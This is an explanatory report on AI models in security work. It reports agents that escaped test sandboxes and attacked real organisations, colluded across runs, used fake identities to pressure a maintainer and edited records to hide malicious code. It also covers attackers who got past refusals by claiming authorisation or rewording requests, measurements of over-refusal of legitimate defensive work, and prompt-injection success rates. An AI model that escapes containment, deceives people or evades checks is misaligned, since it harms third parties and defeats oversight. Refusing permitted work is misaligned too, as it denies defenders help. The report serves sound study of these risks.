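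In half of the trials, the model had to infer the broken rule from the code. In the others, the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule, out of 21 | Bugs found with the rule, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine, of 13 the model found by reading the code |

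The two simplest methods, which consist mostly of reading and reasoning, did best by a wide margin. But supplying the exact rule that the bug broke made more difference than which of the two was used. This is a good reason to list intended behaviour before searching, as GitHub does. A real team would gain less than the researchers did, because it has to guess which of its many rules a bug has broken.

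The scoring also relied on comparison with a repaired version, which a bug hunter doesn't have. Since one successful input out of 1,000 was enough, the results measure how many known bugs the model could trigger but not how many false reports it would have sent to a maintainer.

Newer models did much better. Without the rule, agentic code review found one bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Opus 4.5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2. Some of this improvement could come from memorization. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 that became public later.

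Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve. Memory may have helped it with the twelve, or the nine may be harder to find. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs, yet it also did worse on the nine, finding one of them and four of the other twelve. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found five bugs that no model seemed to remember, and Sonnet 4.5 found none of those.

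The runs also found 316 other bugs in the same old versions. A language model verified them and removed duplicates, which is weaker evidence than a maintainer's confirmation. But maintainers had already fixed or already knew about 189 of them (about 60%), which independently confirms those bugs. Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

The researchers also found new flaws in other software. Through code review, they found one in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware, and another in macOS. The Caliptra flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware, and the macOS flaw could have given a local user full control of the machine. Using informal proofs, they found several dozen problems in the compiler for the programming language Rust. In one case, the compiler accepted code that read memory the program had already freed, an error Rust is supposed to prevent.

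### Large totals and what stands behind them

Two well-known searches for vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser used Anthropic's models. The earlier one produced 22 CVEs from 122 inputs that crashed the browser, according to *when your agent finds a vulnerability*, a post on a personal blog. The other 100 inputs weren't necessarily false alarms, because several inputs can trigger the same flaw and some crashes are no use to an attacker. In the later search, which used Mythos Preview, Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, that is more than ten times what an older model found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. The figure counts only repairs, not the reports Mozilla's engineers had to read.

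The totals for whole programmes are much larger. The table combines figures from HotHardware, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026).

| Search in 2026 | Reported flaws | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects | 6,202 rated high or critical | Security firms checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6% |
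| Cloudflare's scan of its own critical systems | About 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical | Cloudflare |
| Project Glasswing partners, April to July | At least 129,000 | The partners |
| Palo Alto Networks' scan of 3,915 open-source projects | 14,090 | The system that found them |

The 90.6% figure is the most informative in the table because its denominator is known and people other than the finders did the checking. However, the firms were part of Anthropic's programme and saw just over a quarter of the flagged flaws.

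The 129,000 verified vulnerabilities come from a survey of a limited number of Anthropic's partners, who can decide for themselves what counts as verified. Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger, but that is an extrapolation by the company that sells the model. Anthropic found another 5,500 vulnerabilities by scanning open-source code itself between April and October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 have a high or critical rating so far.

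Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has published the total that is hardest to check, because it hasn't named any affected projects and only 85 of its 14,090 findings matched anything in the public record. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after the company's system, NOVA, had found them, which is good evidence that NOVA finds some real flaws before other people do. But the matches don't establish that the other 14,005 findings are real. The company classified only 8% of the findings as kinds that fuzzers handle well. The other 92%, such as broken access control, don't cause crashes, so the accuracy of the total depends on how well NOVA judges what the code was supposed to do.

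Other developers' results are hard to compare with these. Lair credits Google's Big Sleep with finding a memory bug in SQLite that attackers already knew about, and twenty more flaws in projects such as FFmpeg. OpenAI's Codex Security instead builds a threat model of a repository, tests each new change against it and uses a sandbox to validate what it finds. This helps the owner of the code more than an outsider auditing it for the first time.

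Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That count may include very minor issues. These totals can't be used to rank the developers, because each depends on how much code people searched and what they counted.

Demonstrations on single targets have the opposite weakness. YesWeHack, a company that runs bug bounties, published a series of articles in which it tried coding agents on practice websites. One article, *How to use Codex for Bug Bounty research* (Pwnii, 2026), describes how Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol attacked two "mystery labs" without being told what kind of flaw to look for. In one lab, Codex took under four minutes to exploit a flaw that let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. In the other, it became an administrator in 74 seconds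 by abusing the token that identified the user.

These were single runs, and another attempt might take ten times as long or fail. The labs are also public exercises that always contain a flaw. Pwnii warns against comparing the times with YesWeHack's earlier test of Claude Code, because the scope, prompts, tools and conditions were different. The series therefore can't be used to rank agents, but it does show that Codex can solve such exercises without a hint.

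### What reaches the maintainers

The best public record of how these reports look to the maintainers who receive them comes from curl, an open-source program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of false reports written with AI, some of which described crashes that had never happened in functions that didn't exist.

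Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports practically disappeared between spring and October. In the few months before October, curl received hundreds of reports, all involving AI to some extent. They were typically accurate and usually included a good proof of concept, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job.

Accurate reports take longer to deal with. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a technical meeting, says each one takes hours to days of work, most of it spent deciding whether the problem is a vulnerability. The repair is usually quick. In one week of October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would create 30 hours of daily work for a small team.

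Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) presents this as a survival measure, because the main maintainers felt overloaded. The drawback is that attackers can read the reports before a fix is ready. But over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the policy moves most of the work into the open while keeping the most dangerous flaws private.

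Ten days later, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug with no real security consequence | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong; the suggested change would have created the flaw | 1 |

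The maintainers found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, almost exactly the share that the security firms confirmed in Anthropic's larger scan. But only 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities. A vendor could therefore call the batch 91% accurate even though eight out of nine reports would distract a maintainer who wanted only security flaws. Some of the gap between real problems and vulnerabilities arose because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. Still, 80% of this batch were ordinary bugs, compared with around 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

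Another company, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, did much better on the same code. It says that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August, and that 24 of them became CVEs (AISLE, 2026). The source is a press release, but it quotes Stenberg praising the accuracy of the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. AISLE also searched the code first, which may have left fewer serious flaws for OSS-Scanner to find in November. Even so, the difference suggests that selecting findings carefully before reporting them can spare maintainers a lot of work.

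GitHub Security Lab's researchers check every report by hand, generally leave out lower-severity findings, and send reports from their own accounts so that maintainers have a person to question. They also help write and test the fix. Stöckli believes these practices contribute to the lab's stated fix rate of 95%. He doesn't say how many reports that rate is based on, and it excludes findings the lab chose not to report.

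Under GitHub's filter, curl's maintainers would have received hardly any of the 45 reports, because Anthropic had rated 44 of them as low severity. They would have saved days of work but might not have learned of the five real vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have taken on some of that work by having people review the reports before sending them, as GitHub does.

The Linux kernel has more maintainers than curl but also far more code. Carlini's sweep left several hundred unchecked crashes, and the December study added more than 100 bugs in just one part of the kernel, the eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run in the kernel. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft, despite its resources, also struggled to fix the flaws in its code fast enough.

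Agents can also write repairs, but the repairs need checking as much as the reports do. Researchers at Northwestern University had Claude models patch 112 real security bugs, then ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the true fix. The newest model's patches stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time (Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026)). One AI-style patch for a bug in the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

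About a third of the patches that seemed to work did not do what the maintainers wanted. A maintainer who accepted one might close the report with the flaw still there. This is a good reason to ask for a test of the intended behaviour with each patch, not only proof that the crash has gone.

### What human testers still do better

People are still better at deciding which bugs matter, though it is unclear by how much. Stenberg says AI is good at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context. The models often can't tell whether a bug is a vulnerability or judge how severe it is. He adds that human reporters had the same trouble. Every report to curl now involves AI, so he has no purely human reports from the same period for comparison.

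Models are improving at one part of this judgement, checking that an attacker can actually reach a flaw. Engineers at the database company Materialize found that Claude Opus 4.7 discovered no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but gave fewer false reports, because it looked at more of the code to confirm that a bug could happen end to end. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* calls the comparison limited and notes that the extra checking uses far more tokens.

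Chaining flaws together also used to be human work. PentesterLab (2026) discusses a case in which an AI system found memory errors in Oj, a Ruby library, but people still had to do substantial research to use two of them to take control of a GitLab server. But Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview could build such chains, while other models found many of the same bugs without connecting them.

In October, Anthropic claimed that an unreleased model had combined four flaws in Chrome to escape the browser's sandbox. The company said its work on Chrome had led to 62 CVEs, all rated high or critical. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that nobody has independently repeated the tests. If the claim holds, it is no longer safe to assume that only people can chain vulnerabilities.

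Surveys haven't established how practitioners divide the work with agents, and vendors run the main ones. Anthropic asked its Glasswing partners how many flaws they had found. HackerOne, which earns money from human testers, asked organisations how many of their AI systems they test. Neither result shows which parts of a bug hunt people do better than agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. The sessions covered coding in general, so the findings may not hold for security work, but they fit Quarkslab's experience, where the agents read the code and a researcher chooses which suspicions to pursue.

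People can also explain a flaw more briefly than AI tools do. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, even when the problem is simple. He would like submitters to begin with a short paragraph in their own words.

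## Authorisation and scope in security work with agents

Anyone can download curl's code and have an agent attack a copy on their own machine. But breaking into a live system without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries. Before an agent attacks a live system, somebody has to decide whether the person requesting the attack may do so (authorisation) and whether the agent may touch that particular system (scope).

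Authorisation and scope don't always go together. Suppose the online shop with the invoice flaw hires a tester. She may attack the shop, but another company handles its card payments, and the shop can't give her permission to attack that company. If her agent moves from the checkout page to the payment company and starts looking for flaws there, it is out of scope, even though she is authorised to test the shop. A criminal who tells an agent to attack only the shop has set a clear scope but has no authorisation.

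### Why a sentence in the prompt isn't enough

The tester might begin her prompt with "I am authorised to test this shop", but a criminal can type the same words. The facts that distinguish the tester from the criminal, such as a signed contract, are outside the conversation. Often the only difference between a red team exercise and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report", according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

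An instruction about scope can fail even when the person who wrote it is honest. The agent may misjudge which servers belong to the shop, lose the instruction when the harness summarises a long session, or find that it can't finish the task without going out of scope. A network rule that blocks every address except the shop's test server doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or concludes.

### Attackers who posed as testers

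In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

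The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself because real penetration testers request the same jobs, and the agents didn't see the malicious purpose. Judging each request more carefully might therefore have made little difference.

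Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People made a few decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in and which data to take. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to validate its findings, as bug hunters do. The sustained activity eventually led to the attackers being detected. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

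Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Check Point Research, part of a security company, notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could look for. Independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason.

A case from 2026 is better documented because the attacker's own logs survived. He had put Claude Code and Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his working directory and gave it to OALABS Research. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. He was clearly a novice, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, and at one point asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name.

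His prompts were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude worked out the rest, from finding exposed services to writing exploits and collecting data. He described the work as an authorised red team exercise or security research. Across all those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 issued nine policy blocks and GPT-5.2-Codex issued one, and he got past most of them by rewording the request. The counts cover recorded policy blocks, so they may omit refusals that a model gave in its reply.

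Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. This is one of the few points where his requests differed from a tester's, since clients don't normally ask how much ransom their data could bring. He still eventually got a list of strategies that included extortion and selling access. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

He got the Claude agent from a software developer's compromised server rather than installing it himself. The developer had used it for months on website design and similar projects, so its history would have looked like an ordinary customer's.

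These cases don't seem to be isolated. Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using such tools and easily bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk actors. Both samples consist of people who were careless or got caught, so they can't be used to estimate what share of security requests come from criminals.

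### What refusals cost defenders

Developers could respond by making their models refuse more requests, but models already refuse a good deal of legitimate work. OALABS Research ran into several Claude policy blocks while building a tool to read the attacker's logs.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refuse legitimate security requests. All 2,390 prompts were legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They used text patterns to identify refusals.

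| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation or a training context | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| About making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About reading logs | 0% |

Claude had the highest refusal rate, at 19.5%, and Llama the lowest, at 6.6%. The researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so a student whose request was recorded as refused may still have received some help.

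The students who said they were authorised got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them. Another explanation is that people mention their authorisation when a request sounds bad. When the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That supports Campbell and colleagues' explanation, but some of the drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try.

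In the study, prompts that combined attack terms with a claim of authorisation had a refusal rate of 50%. That rate is based on only about five refusals, since the published percentages imply that the group contained about ten prompts.

All three models date from 2024, and no study of this kind covers the models that defenders use now. The evidence from 2026 is less complete. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. According to the French technology site Clubic, Gemini CLI refused to attack the target in YesWeHack's tests on practice websites, even after the tester explained that the exercise was authorised. Codex and Claude Code went ahead, but these were single runs.

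OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for much more sensitive requests, such as building exploit chains or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved organisations, completed 95.0%. OpenAI presumably wants a low rate for the general public because these answers would be as useful to an attacker as to a tester. The figures can't be compared with the 12.2% for the students, who mostly asked for help with defence.

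One proposal is to ignore what people say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, would have developers judge the technical content of a request on five points:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much damage the attack could do
- how technically complex the request is
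- how much it would help defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it

This would help the students, because a request to secure a server would score well whatever words it contained. It would also make false claims of authorisation pointless. But it can't distinguish a penetration test from a break-in when both require the same scan of the same server, so a developer who used it would still have to refuse both or help with both.

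OALABS Research argues against broader refusals because attackers could switch to less restrictive models, such as Kimi, while defenders would lose their tools. Attackers could switch, but the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, so they apparently found these models useful enough to tolerate being blocked occasionally. Making those models refuse more would probably hinder some attackers, but it would also hinder every tester who couldn't prove who they were.

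### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to settle authorisation partly outside the conversation, by checking a person or organisation in advance and then relaxing some safeguards for the approved account. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the help pages for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Checks |
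|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, account security |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of competence, staff background checks and network controls |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with permission | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The above, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
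| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking repairs | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Identity, trustworthiness, risk and intended use |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | The same, with separate approval for the strongest cyber model |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

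Some of these checks protect against stolen accounts. The novice's Claude agent had belonged to somebody else, and a thief who took over a verified tester's account would also get the tester's extra permissions. Anthropic therefore requires organisations to replace API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. But it accepts an organisation's own statement that it has the required security controls. OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys since September.

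Approved users still get some refusals. OpenAI screens requests with safeguards separate from the model, and the model itself has also learned to refuse some requests. In August, Daybreak Blue removed the separate safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still completed only 2.0% of the most sensitive requests, up from 1.5%. Anthropic also warns approved users that permitted work may still be blocked.

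Individuals can't apply for either company's offensive tiers. That excludes many bug bounty hunters, who usually work alone and often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Anthropic does offer them Defense Access, which covers validation and includes its most capable Mythos models. OpenAI offers them Daybreak Blue, but it doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. This partly reverses the situation in April, when Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plans for broad access with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

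New testing firms are also at a disadvantage. If a firm has no accreditation, CVE credit or similar proof, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Firms need further approval to work for clients, and can show clients only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in services for customers, and refers companies that want this to a partner programme.

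Verification makes false claims harder to make but not impossible. A state-backed group could register a company and hire certified testers, although this would leave more evidence than typing a false claim to a model. Both programmes also depend on the ordinary safeguards on standard models, because checking testers' identities achieves little if everyone else can get the same help by claiming to be a tester. GTG-1002 and the novice had no special access and didn't need any, because the standard models accepted their stories.

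The programmes also leave scope largely to the user. OpenAI tells approved users that they may attack only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Neither company describes checking who owns each target before an attack begins. Both rely on monitoring to catch people who break the rules, and Anthropic requires most participants to agree to data retention for this purpose.

### Tests that reached real systems

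In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. IBM reports that they got past the test's restrictions by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research systems to the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

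METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on another company. In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents attacked the company to do better on a test. OpenAI said they were after the answers, while METR thought they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked.

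Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of them, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Meta then reported that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access and the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular, the security firm running Meta's test, said the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

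The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most useful numbers in its *Incident Report* (2026). The report covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, where the agents had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them.

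Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

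The 21% is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. But this was general monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI has since made several changes:

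- Evaluators have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
- Finer network controls will limit what agents on the simulated networks can reach.
- New monitoring will flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- Extra checks will confirm that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and has planned an independent review with METR. ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI rebuilt its version in hardened, isolated environments with strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

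### Bad tests or models that go too far

Some people mostly blame the tests. The testers gave models offensive goals, reduced their safeguards and in several cases left a way out of the test environment. Bri Kopecki, an engineer at IBM, said the cause was AI "not having the right groundwork and rules set into place". On this view, the agents did what the testers had asked for, but in a place where they shouldn't have been able to do it.

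In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for a model pursuing its goal past limits that a person would have understood without being told. The term refers to the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. A human tester who couldn't solve a practice exercise, for example, wouldn't normally invent several people to deceive a stranger.

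The case for blaming the tests is strongest for Meta and Anthropic, because misconfigurations gave their models access that nobody had intended. It is weakest for OpenAI, whose agents treated a restriction as part of the problem to solve and broke through it to get out.

AISI's runs support both explanations. The agents had permission to use the internet, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI suspects nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But some agents went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

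The differences between models also suggest that the tests weren't the whole cause. All seven worked on the same two networks, but only two of the models took unsanctioned actions. The other five may have been more restrained, or lacked the skill to try anything similar. Anthropic reported that its latest model stopped pursuing its target once it recognised it had reached the real internet, so a capable model can respond differently.

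That example depends on the model recognising where it is. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model in the worst case recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, calling it malicious would be a mistake. But the maintainer would have faced the same danger, and telling the model never to harm real people might not have helped.

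AISI later tested this behaviour entirely in simulation. The task didn't call for a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, and the available targets were out of scope. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for Astra.

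These results make it hard to blame the out-of-scope attacks on accidental internet access alone. But they count only completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to go out of scope and its skill at doing so. Astra may have tried more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, or succeeded more often when it tried. Either way, its higher rate is a concern for anyone who has to contain it. The rates can't be used to predict how often a customer's agent would do this, because customers normally use the models with classifiers on.

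The two explanations are fairly compatible. Mistakes in the tests gave the agents opportunities, and the models' persistence led some agents to use them. Customers will probably make similar mistakes, since specialist evaluators did, so fixing only the tests would leave customers exposed. Training models to respect limits should help, but evaluators can't rely on that training when their job is to find out whether it worked.

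### Enforcing scope outside the model

The tester could start with a copy of the online shop that contains invented customers. She would let the agent's machine reach only that copy and give the agent credentials that work nowhere else. If the agent tried to attack the payment company, its connection would fail and she would receive an alert.

OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak users to run security work away from production systems and the open internet, test the sandbox's boundaries regularly, and enforce the list of permitted systems and actions through the harness's permissions. It also encourages them to switch Codex from full access to a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. The reviewer can make mistakes, so this mode works best alongside the network rule.

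Agents often need some outside access, if only to download tools. AISI allowed it for that reason, and the agents used it to contact people. Allowing only a few well-known sites doesn't fully solve the problem, as the leak through GitHub in Roblox's test showed. The tester can avoid it by downloading the tools before the agent starts.

Bug bounties are harder because the target is usually a live site. A bounty hunter can limit the agent to the addresses in the published rules, but an agent that stays on the right server can still read real customers' invoices or cancel their orders. Network controls can't be used to separate test orders from real ones, so the hunter also has to create test accounts, limit what the agent may change and approve risky steps personally.

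## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts to get an email assistant to leak a private message, and two of them work. The rate per attempt is 2%, but the rate per goal is 100%, because the team had one goal and achieved it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name suggests a share of attacks, while the rates in jailbreak research are normally shares of goals.

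### One contest, three rates

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and the prizes totalled $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one of them, entrants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user despite having information that the user was 14. Automated judges scored the attempts, and entrants could appeal to experts from AISI.

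| What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million) | 3.4% |
| One session between an entrant and an agent | 12.7% |
| One harmful behaviour, with all the entrants' attempts combined | 100% |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the second and third rates, and the first is calculated from its totals. A vendor quoting 3.4% and a critic quoting 100% would both be right. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, a large difference that the overall session rate doesn't show.

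The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, most models came close to 100%. These rates are much higher than 3.4% partly because the organisers had excluded the failed attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later contest, almost certainly the one that NIST helped to analyse. It reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts (3.2%), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The similar rate in the earlier contest, 3.4%, doesn't mean that agents had made no progress, because the later contest used different models, allowed only indirect injections, and also required entrants to get the agent to hide the attack from its user.

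Gray Swan has since turned the contest into a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, followed by a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses. It calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, though Reflection, the developer of Beam, is one of the sponsors.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

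If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

This calculation assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that attempts succeed 2% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 1%. After 100 attempts per task, the attacker has succeeded on about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or about 43% overall. Two products with the same average rate can therefore offer different protection against a persistent attacker.

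Published results show a gap of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Predicted, if attempts were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
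| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Some targets were probably much harder to break than others, or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones to add much. Either way, nobody could have calculated the 63% from the 4.7%, so a developer has to make 100 attempts to find out what that many would achieve.

Resending the same prompt raises an attacker's chance of success less than trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and estimated that an attacker who resends one prompt succeeds within ten attempts 93.6% of the time, less often than with independent attempts. One phrasing of the injection worked 50% of the time and another 4%. A warning in the model's prompt lowered the estimated ten-attempt rate only from 99.8% to 99.5%. One small model can't represent commercial agents, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies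 to them too. A defence that stops many single attempts may do little against an attacker who makes ten.

### What no successes can show

If the true success rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

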